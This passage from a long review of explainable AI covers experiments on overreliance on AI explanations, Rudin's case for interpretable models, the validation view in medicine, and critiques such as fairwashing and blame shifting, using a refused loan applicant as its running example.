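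People and AI together sometimes did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Bansal's group pointed out that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, agreeing with the AI more often tends to raise people's accuracy, even if the explanations don't help them recognise its mistakes.

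Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a language model. In August 2024 they gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

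Unlike explanations from LIME or SHAP, these were arguments that the answer was true, not attempts to describe how the model had reached it.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy (half the answers wrong) | Calculated accuracy if 90% of answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
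| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 on average, almost the same as for right answers. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the easiest ways to discover a mistake. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one without an explanation, compared with 28% with an explanation.

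Sources alone led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as warranted trust requires, even though they clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, the explanation undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

The last column of the table uses the formula above and assumes that people would behave the same way with a much more reliable system. Then an explanation alone would help more than sources alone, because there would be fewer wrong answers for it to make convincing. But a person who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, which is better than any of these results. Explanations can thus increase both overreliance and overall accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

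Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong without help, and participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. People would probably reject more of the wrong answers in everyday use, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

### When people did catch mistakes

Some experiments have reduced overreliance. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tried to make people think before they took an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation to appear, or ask to see it.

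These obstacles, which Buçinca's group called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore reject the ones that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, so the method may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the system recommends.

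In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued that people overrely on AI partly because checking it is not worth the effort. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. An explanation might show the AI's route as a line through the maze. If the suggested exit is wrong, the line has to cross a wall, and looking for that crossing takes much less time than solving the maze.

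In difficult mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. In easier ones they made little difference, since people could check the answer almost as quickly without them. Participants also overrelied less when the explanation was easier to read or when they could earn more money for a correct answer. Vasconcelos's group concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough.

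Some of Kim and colleagues' explanations had a similar effect by accident. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, and three questions are too few for a firm conclusion. But the result fits the maze experiments, because comparing the two population figures is much easier than finding out independently what share of South Americans live in Brazil.

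Other researchers have tried giving people less explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. This increased agreement with the AI overall but reduced overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the idea that supporting explanations should appear when the user's trust is low. Someone about to dismiss good advice has a reason to read the explanation critically, while someone who already trusts the system may just take it as reassurance.

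### What 34 systems told their users

Robert Hoffman, one of the psychologists who worked on DARPA's programme, thought many AI explanations gave people too little to work with. He came to criticise the programme's early account of how explanation helps for treating users as people to be "spoon-fed", when in practice they have to build their own understanding by comparing cases and testing guesses.

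Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, devised a seven-level scale for how well an explanation supports that effort. They found 165 reports on explainable AI, of which only 33 described the development of a system and included explanations generated by a machine. These 33 reports covered 34 systems, and the researchers rated each system at the highest level that any part of its explanation reached.

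| Level | What the user can learn | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which features the AI used | 9 |
| 2 | Examples it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | The rules or reasoning it followed | 6 |
| 5 | Why it made its mistakes | 0 |
| 6 | What would change the result | 12 |
| 7 | How to correct the system, which also adapts to the user | 2 |

Afroogh and colleagues cite this study as evidence that most explainable AI is shallow, but its scores are more mixed, with 14 systems at the three lowest levels and 14 at the two highest. The empty row is more worrying for warranted trust, because an officer who knows why a model fails can watch for the next failure. One Level 6 system, for self-driving cars, did also explain the causes of accidents, though.

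The scale measures what kind of information an explanation contains, not whether it helps anyone. Any counterfactual counts as Level 6, near the top, even a single sentence telling an applicant what income would have got her the loan. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment model is at Level 1, even though some participants could read the entire formula. The scoring also required a lot of judgement. The first two raters agreed on only about half the systems, and the team then refined its definitions until everyone agreed.

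Hoffman and colleagues also found that only 11 of the original 165 reports described experiments with people. Most developers had shown that their software could produce an explanation but had not found out what users would do with it.

### Why the results differ

A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They helped in some experiments and did harm in others, and the experiments differ in several ways that could account for this.

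Whether an explanation helps depends partly on the difficulty of the task. If people can easily solve a problem, they gain little from an explanation, as in the smaller mazes. If they know almost nothing about the subject, they may have no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants probably had no idea what proportion of a lung is water. The larger mazes were unusual because they were hard to solve but anyone could check the answer.

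The time and effort of checking also matter. Online participants earn a few dollars and lose nothing if they accept bad advice, so it is reasonable for them to hurry. A loan officer has more at stake but may have forty applications to process that day. The results from Turek and Poursabzi-Sangdeh suggest that an explanation can make checking take more time and effort when it gives people more to read.

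Expertise could make explanations more useful or less. Kim and colleagues note that some signs of an unreliable answer are hard to spot without knowledge of the subject, which suggests that specialists should benefit more from explanations than the general public. But specialists who can judge a case well on their own may need them less. Most of these experiments used ordinary people, so they cannot settle the question. Doctors and judges have taken part in separate experiments.

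The biggest difference may be whether the explanation lets the user verify the answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this, and that most do not. A line through a maze proves that an exit is correct. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but a person still has to read the review to know whether it was positive. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes the related complaint that developers design explanations to describe how a model turns inputs into outputs, without thinking much about how people will use them.

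In lending, an explanation can help a loan officer verify only some of a model's mistakes. If the explanation shows that the model used an income of £24,000 and the applicant's payslip shows £42,000, the officer can correct the figure and run the model again. If the income is right but the model has underestimated her chance of repaying, no explanation of her score will reveal the mistake, because nobody can check in advance whether she would repay. The officer could only ask how often the model had been right about similar applicants, and the lender would need records of past loans to answer.

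## The view that AI should be understandable by design or judged by testing

Some critics think requiring explanations of black-box models is a mistake, because a separate method that guesses at how a model reached its output is too unreliable. They disagree about what to require instead. Rudin wants organisations to use interpretable models for any decision that deeply affects someone's life. Others, many of them writing about medicine, would accept a black box that has passed good enough tests. The refused loan applicant would get a scorecard she could check herself under Rudin's rule, but only evidence that the lender's model is usually right under the other approach.

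### Why Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes

Rudin argues that even an explanation that reproduces almost all of a model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In American data both are correlated with race, so a second model, built to explain the first, could make nearly the same predictions from race. A defendant who relied on that explanation would believe that the original model rated him high-risk because he is black, although it never used his race.

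An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a model. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a husky. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost identical. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't see the problem.

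Rudin also objects on practical grounds. People often have to combine a model's score with facts it doesn't include, and they can't do this well if they don't know what it already includes. Complicated models also need a lot of data entry. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, which requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

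In her view, what counts as interpretable depends on the field. Usually it means that the designers have restricted the model's form to make it usable by people or consistent with what they know about the subject. A lender might limit its model to a few rules, or require that a higher income never lowers the score.

### Three rules that matched a commercial score

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of three descriptions:

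- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- a person of any age with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the rule list f that makes this sum as small as possible:

(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

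The number λ is how much accuracy people would give up for one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical proofs to discard large groups of lists at once. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS's predictions of rearrest on ten sets of test cases. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. The rule lists were easier to read than COMPAS but no fairer by one measure, since both wrongly predicted rearrest far more often for black defendants than for white ones.

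COMPAS is a weak benchmark because it gets a third of cases wrong and experts designed it by hand, without standard machine learning. The comparison therefore shows that courts did not need a secret formula to reach this level of accuracy, but it does not show that three rules can match the best available model. Rudin cites other research for that broader claim, in which interpretable methods and standard machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well.

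### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers assume a trade-off between how accurate a model is and how well people can understand it. DARPA illustrated this with a graph when it announced its explainable AI programme. Rudin points out that the graph had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

Rudin's own claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables listing people's income or number of missed payments, where each entry is meaningful in itself. She argues that simple and complicated methods usually do about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared it properly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

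Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The bigger improvements came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

She also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. When data is limited, many different models may predict almost equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. However, such a model may not exist, and it may be hard to find even if it does.

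Later results are mixed. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which people can read as a set of graphs, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, which beat the leading methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A readable model that matched the best black box in 2018 may therefore no longer match the best one. But most of the methods TabPFN beat were also black boxes, so the result does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a scorecard.

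It is harder to say what a readable model would be for images, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin and other researchers have proposed a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. In 2021, however, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network can measure similarity differently from the way people judge it. Noise too faint for people to see could change which parts the network treated as alike. The network computes its answer from the comparisons it displays, but people may not understand why it rates two parts as similar.

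Text is the hardest case. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's choice is no longer available in many fields because nobody can replace a large language model with a short list of rules. Leonelli would instead limit the language model's role. In a benefits office, it would extract facts such as income and employment status from a claimant's documents. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how facts affect one another's probability, would then assess the claim. Experts would draw the diagram in advance, and the claimant could dispute a particular fact or connection in it. Leonelli acknowledges that extracting the facts is the weak point. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will calculate correctly from the wrong income, although the claimant could at least see the figure.

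Rudin has proposed two laws to encourage interpretable models. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her colleagues describe a version of the ban in which the organisation must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They accept that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. An organisation can hardly prove that no such model exists, because its own failed attempts do not show that nobody could succeed. The reporting rule would be easier to apply and would produce evidence about accuracy from real lenders and hospitals.

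### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never required the kind of understanding that critics demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

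London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler, some patients will suffer from the extra mistakes, so he called a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice". *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes some uses of black boxes, treats the examples of aspirin and lithium as the best objection to its own view. The position now has a name, the "Validation View", according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

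A model can pass a test of accuracy and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that was better than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Testing the network on more records from similar hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since its predictions were correct. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and change it.

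Advocates of testing can reply that hospitals should test what happens when doctors use a model, as well as whether its predictions are right. *OASIS +*, a 2021 study of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, recommends testing models like medicines. Doctors would see the model's results for some randomly chosen patients and not for others, and hospitals would adopt the model if the first group did better. Such a trial might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after some patients had missed the care they needed, whereas a readable model could have exposed it beforehand.

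A drug also stays the same wherever doctors prescribe it, whereas a model may work worse on a different hospital's patients. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of understanding mechanisms in medicine, notes that models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have performed worse in outside tests. It describes a doctor who sees a 73% risk of sepsis for a patient who looks well. If the hospital has good evidence that the score is accurate for such patients, the doctor can act without knowing the reason for the score. Without that evidence, it would help to know whether the score was based on a worrying change or something irrelevant.

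London's critics also question whether accuracy is all that patients need. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that doctors may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build understandable systems. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when hospitals ration care. A patient who loses a place in intensive care to someone else is in a similar position to a refused borrower, because a decision that is good for patients overall may still be bad for him.

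Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* supports explaining black boxes after the fact, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help doctors use a system well and justify their decisions.

### Explaining decisions instead of machines

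Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that people need explanations because of the harm a decision may do, whether a person or a program makes it. Robbins therefore considers it a mistake for lists of AI principles to demand explicable AI. On this view, a lender should explain a refusal even if a person made the decision, but nobody needs to explain how software sorts holiday photographs.

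The catch in the title is that people can judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable only if they already know which reasons are acceptable. Robbins argues that if they know this, they can write the rules themselves and do not need machine learning. That conclusion goes too far, because a lender may know that income and missed payments are legitimate considerations and still need data to find out how much weight to give each.

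In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that the answer depends on whether anyone can check the output. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy, so it hardly matters which feature of the mole the software used. By contrast, nobody can verify that a program has picked the best candidate for a job, because even if the new employee does well, someone else might have done better. In such cases people have to judge the reasons, and Robbins thinks that methods like SHAP cannot provide them reliably, because nobody can compare the explanation with the patterns the model used. He recommends avoiding black boxes wherever people need to understand the decision. This puts him in agreement with London on diagnosing moles, but with Rudin on hiring and loans.

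The biopsy is an incomplete check because doctors will usually perform one only if the software suspects cancer. If the software wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. Similarly, lenders find out whether the people they accept repay their loans, but not whether the people they refuse would have.

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued more broadly that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal makes them overlook other solutions, such as statistical tests for discrimination. Krishnan's argument works best for aims like this, which concern large numbers of people. It works less well for an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time, because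 any useful answer will be an explanation.

### Certification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify AI systems instead of explaining them to users. They think post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. Like Rudin, they hold that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. They argue that an imperfect one needs another model to explain how it differs from the original, and so on without end. This second argument is weak, because people can use an approximate explanation if they know roughly how far to rely on it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest measuring how often an explanation's predictions agree with the model's, including after small changes to the inputs.

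The proposal doesn't depend on that argument. Qualified people in each field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. Afroogh and colleagues suggest standard tests, expert review panels, certificates that record how well a system performed under controlled conditions, and continuing audits of its accuracy in different settings. Other experts would also be able to challenge its outputs. Ordinary users would rely on the experts' approval, as patients take prescriptions without understanding pharmacology. Researchers could keep studying how models work internally, but users wouldn't have to wait for that research to finish before relying on a system.

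Checking every output would be safer than certifying the system as a whole, but a hospital saves little time if a radiologist has to re-examine every scan. Certification takes less work but lets individual mistakes through. Afroogh and colleagues also admit that experts may share the biases of their profession, that approval could be slow, and that powerful interests might capture the process.

The comparison with prescriptions is also less reassuring for a borrower, because the lender's expert works for the lender and not for her.

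### Whether machines face a higher standard

London's argument about medicine is partly that demanding explanations only from AI is inconsistent, since doctors also make judgements they can't fully explain. In 2019 John Zerilli and co-authors argued more generally that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can say that a missed payment worried her, but she can't describe what happened in her brain, and nobody asks her to. Zerilli and his co-authors thought AI should give the same everyday kind of reasons.

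This is a good objection to demands for a complete account of a neural network's inner workings. It has less force against Rudin, because a lender that can't make a loan officer's mind readable can still choose a readable scorecard, and may lose little or nothing by doing so.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified. They described two kinds of situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and applied their arguments to areas including automated transport.

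Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare how well people and software can explain their decisions. Software can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and it does not feel social pressure. But unlike a person, it can answer an unexpected question months later only if its designers planned for it. For example, if a lender never recorded its applicants' ages, nobody can check afterwards whether the model used other facts as a substitute for age.

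In 2017 they recommended holding AI to the same standard as people for the time being, so that it must explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise an organisation could escape its duties by handing decisions to software. They expected the right standard to change as the technology did. Scale already makes a difference, because a faulty model repeats its mistake across every branch, while a careless loan officer affects only the people she deals with. That is a strong reason to test models more thoroughly than people, but not necessarily to give each applicant a fuller explanation.

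### What tests cannot tell one applicant

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also compare explanation with two other ways of holding AI to account. One is empirical evidence of how a system performs overall. The other is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that the system always follows a certain rule. The table applies their comparison to the loan.

| Tool | Where it works best | What it could show about the loan |
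|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The goal is hard to define completely, or the inputs may be wrong | The model counted a missed payment that was not the applicant's |
| Empirical evidence | People can measure the results and can wait for some harm to occur | The lender refuses more women than men with similar finances |
| Theoretical guarantee | People can state both the problem and the solution exactly | A higher income never lowers anyone's score |

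Each tool can find things the others miss. A guarantee covers every applicant, including the one who was refused, but only on the point someone has proved. Few real decisions are simple enough for anyone to prove that the outcome was fair.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that empirical evidence cannot settle who was right or wrong in a particular case. Suppose the lender experiments by lending to 1,000 people with the same 46% score as the refused applicant, and 460 of them repay. The score matches the group's repayment rate exactly. But the lender's 50% threshold would normally have excluded all 1,000, including the 460 who repaid. The experiment cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid, or whether the missed payment on her file was really hers.

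Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that under American product liability law, someone hurt by a badly designed product can get compensation without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. They think statistical evidence suits such rules. But unlike someone with a burned hand, a refused borrower can't prove that she was harmed, because she can't prove that she would have repaid the loan. Even a lender willing to compensate applicants it wrongly refused would not know whom to pay.

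## The view that explanations can protect the institutions that give them

Some critics think explanations often do more for the organisations that give them than for the people who receive them. If a lender explains its refusals, for example, applicants may complain less, a regulator may conclude that the lender has nothing to hide, and the lender can go on using the same model. Better methods of explanation would not fully answer this criticism, because it is partly about who writes the explanation and what the recipient can do with it.

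### Seeing a system without being able to change it

People who call for transparency usually assume that an organisation will behave better once others can see what it is doing. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, questioned this in *Seeing without knowing* (2016), which describes ten limits of transparency. One is that exposure changes only organisations that have something to fear from it. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also hide important information among a mass of other records, for example by printing out hundreds of reams. Access does not guarantee understanding, either. After Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system could not say precisely where the fault was.

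Ananny and Crawford would rather people looked across a system, at the organisations, rules and data around the model, than inside it. For the refused loan, this would mean asking who set the 50% threshold, which credit bureau reported the missed payment, and who could make either party change. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it.

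In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology researcher Michael Veale apply this criticism to the GDPR by comparing a right to an explanation with online consent. Websites ask people to accept privacy policies that few read and none can negotiate, so ticking the box mostly gives the company permission to do what it already wanted to do. Edwards and Veale expect the same of explanations, since most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They call the belief that such a right puts people in control a "transparency fallacy". It may be worse than the belief that consent puts people in control, because even a determined expert might learn little from the explanation.

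They also point out that algorithms often harm people as members of a group, while data protection law gives rights to individuals. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask about her own case but can't see whether the lender also refused most of her neighbours. Getting an explanation may also take years. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, won her first ruling in 2019 and was still in court over the explanation in 2025.

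Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call the danger an "illusion of remedy". That illusion may appeal to lawmakers too, because the alternative of insisting on interpretable models may mean accepting less accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), who call explainable AI "fool's gold", want lawmakers to face that choice openly.

### How an explanation can move the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) raises the concern that explanations will draw blame away from a system's designers, a term that includes the companies behind it and their programmers.

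Explanations may shift some of the blame from an institution to its software. When people blame someone, they usually consider the person's reasons for acting, so a program that gives reasons can seem like a person who made a choice, even though punishing it would be useless. People already blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. A customer who is angry with "the algorithm" may never ask which manager decided to use it.

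Explanations may also shift blame to the person the decision is about. A counterfactual explanation tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £28,000, which can make the refusal look like something she could have prevented. But she did not choose the model, the factors or the threshold, and she may have no way to earn more. Lima and colleagues give the example of telling someone that she has too little collateral, which doesn't help her if she owns nothing.

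They say less about users such as loan officers, but note that people close to a harmful decision may be blamed when the designers are responsible. An explanation could make this worse, because an officer who saw the reasons and still approved the refusal looks more at fault than one who saw only a score.

A company could encourage these mistakes on purpose. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a questionable act by having an algorithm carry it out. But they ran no experiment, and the studies they cite measured how much people blame AI systems in general, without comparing systems with and without explanations. Courts could also hold designers responsible whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues reply that lawmakers respond to public opinion and that people may resist laws that conflict with it. They still consider explanations necessary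 for responsible use. They would prioritize interpretable models and want the law to set the duties of designers, users and decision subjects in advance.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A developer who uses SHAP to find a fault wants the most revealing explanation, but a lender that expects a refused applicant to complain has reason to want the least revealing one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that researchers mostly design methods like SHAP for situations like the developer's, while lawmakers mostly have situations like the lender's in mind. People who must keep explaining themselves to each other have a reason to be truthful, since a lie may lose them trust later. That reason is weak when a lender deals with an applicant only once and she cannot check what it tells her.

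The lender can also choose from many explanations. Bordt and colleagues identify four things it controls: the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself, and the data the method uses for comparison. They tested some of these on standard datasets.

- In German credit records with 20 facts about each person, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual.
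- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another, for a typical person about whom both models agreed.
- On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different Shapley values, even for a patient about whom they agreed.

The choice of comparison data can also change Shapley values a great deal. If the lender compares a refused woman with all applicants, the method may attribute part of her low score to her sex, but the method cannot do this if the lender compares her only with other women.

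Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, imagine a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to that group, or if she had twice the income. The second explanation may be equally true and is much less likely to lead to a court case. Martens and colleagues describe a carmaker that blames an accident on the state of the road without mentioning the car's slow brakes.

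Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for the lender to reveal. They are right that no list of reasons is uniquely correct. But if changing only the applicant's sex would reverse the refusal, a lender that knows this and leaves it out of the explanation is concealing a fact about the model.

A dishonest company could also invent a fairer model and present it as an account of the real one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false belief that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a group of people who complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. To answer them, the company uses a program called LaundryML, which adapts CORELS, the software that found the three rules for predicting rearrest. It looks for rules that make this sum small:

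(1 − β) × (share of the black box's decisions that the rules get wrong) + β × (unfairness of the rules) + λ × (number of rules)

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in how often they get a given result. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many sets of rules, and the company picks the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues studied a black box that predicted who earned more than $50,000 from American census data and had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found rules that matched 90.8% of its predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where the gap fell from 17 points to 8 but the rules matched only 74.8% of the predictions. About a quarter of the people in that group would have found that the explanation contradicted their own result.

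Deceiving one person at a time is easier, because the rules have to match only one decision. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had put in the lower income group, the program found rules that gave the same answer and showed no gap among similar people. Rudin recommends that organisations use readable lists of rules to make their decisions, whereas here the list only hides the model that makes them.

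Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such rules can also fit later decisions and other black boxes, which makes the deception hard to detect. Zhou and Joachims (2023) asked in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* how far a company could defend a deliberately discriminatory system in this way. If the people affected could not compare their justifications, the company could give most of them one that they could verify. When all the justifications were public, many contradicted one another. But honest simplification also produces contradictions, and no obvious level of contradiction proved bad faith.

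All of this applies to people too. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses an argument that officials who must publish their reasons will record acceptable ones instead of their real ones. Nguyen fears a worse outcome, that experts will stop acting on any reason the public could not follow.

### What customers prefer to be told

A company that tests which explanations its customers like might unintentionally end up with ones that hide discrimination. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) reports a randomised study of this possibility. In June 2020, 800 members of a consumer panel imagined that an algorithm had refused their request for a bank loan of €1,500 over 26 months. They were divided into eight groups of 100. For half of the groups, the decision was sexist. It was based on a real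 woman in a German credit database whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man, and the participants could see that gender was one of the facts it used.

Within each half, one group got no explanation. Each of the others got a scorecard, a chart of Shapley values or two counterfactuals. When the decision was sexist, the scorecard and the chart included gender. According to the counterfactuals, the bank would have agreed to a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or to one lasting less than 12 months. They left out gender because John-Mathews included only things an applicant could change. The table shows how people reacted to the sexist decision.

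| Explanation | Criticised the decision | Wanted to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Scorecard | 51% | 55% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 37% |

Among people who saw the counterfactuals, about 39% criticised the refusal, whether or not it was sexist. With the scorecard, criticism rose from 35% to 51% when the decision was sexist. John-Mathews concludes that a company which tests explanations on customers and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints will choose counterfactuals, which are the least likely to expose discrimination.

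The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Of the twelve comparisons with the groups that got no explanation, only the fall in criticism from 55% to 38% was statistically significant; the fall in the wish to contest was not. One significant result in twelve could be chance. The participants had not been denied a real loan, and John-Mathews did not observe any company choosing an explanation.

The design exposes a conflict between two purposes of counterfactuals. Leaving out facts that people cannot change makes the advice more useful to someone who wants a loan next time, but it also removes sex, race and age, which they would need for a discrimination complaint.

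Explanations that did mention gender helped people with higher education more than those without. Among participants who saw the scorecard or the Shapley chart, those with higher education criticised the sexist decision more often than the other decision (62% against 46%). Among those without higher education, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (40% against 31%).

### Explanation as a substitute for regulation

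Lima and colleagues think companies could also use explanations for "ethics washing", which means making a show of ethical behaviour to avoid regulation. A company that already explains its decisions can say that it doesn't need to be regulated. They criticised the EU's draft AI Act on similar grounds, because it let developers assess themselves against standards that private organisations could lobby to weaken.

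Companies helped write the principles, producing 19 of the 84 sets of guidelines that Jobin and colleagues counted. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group, wrote in 2019 that industry representatives had pressed the group to drop the term "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He called the resulting guidelines ethics washing. But companies have also employed critics. Crawford was working at Microsoft Research when she and Ananny published their critique of transparency.

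It is harder to show that companies took up explanation to avoid regulation. American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone published AI principles. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both went to court rather than give fuller explanations, which suggests that explanations do not only protect the companies that give them. Google could drop its promise of "relevant explanations, and appeal" in 2025 because the promise was voluntary. The charge of ethics washing therefore fits voluntary explanations, whose content the company controls, better than explanations a court can order.

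### Making explanations harder to misuse

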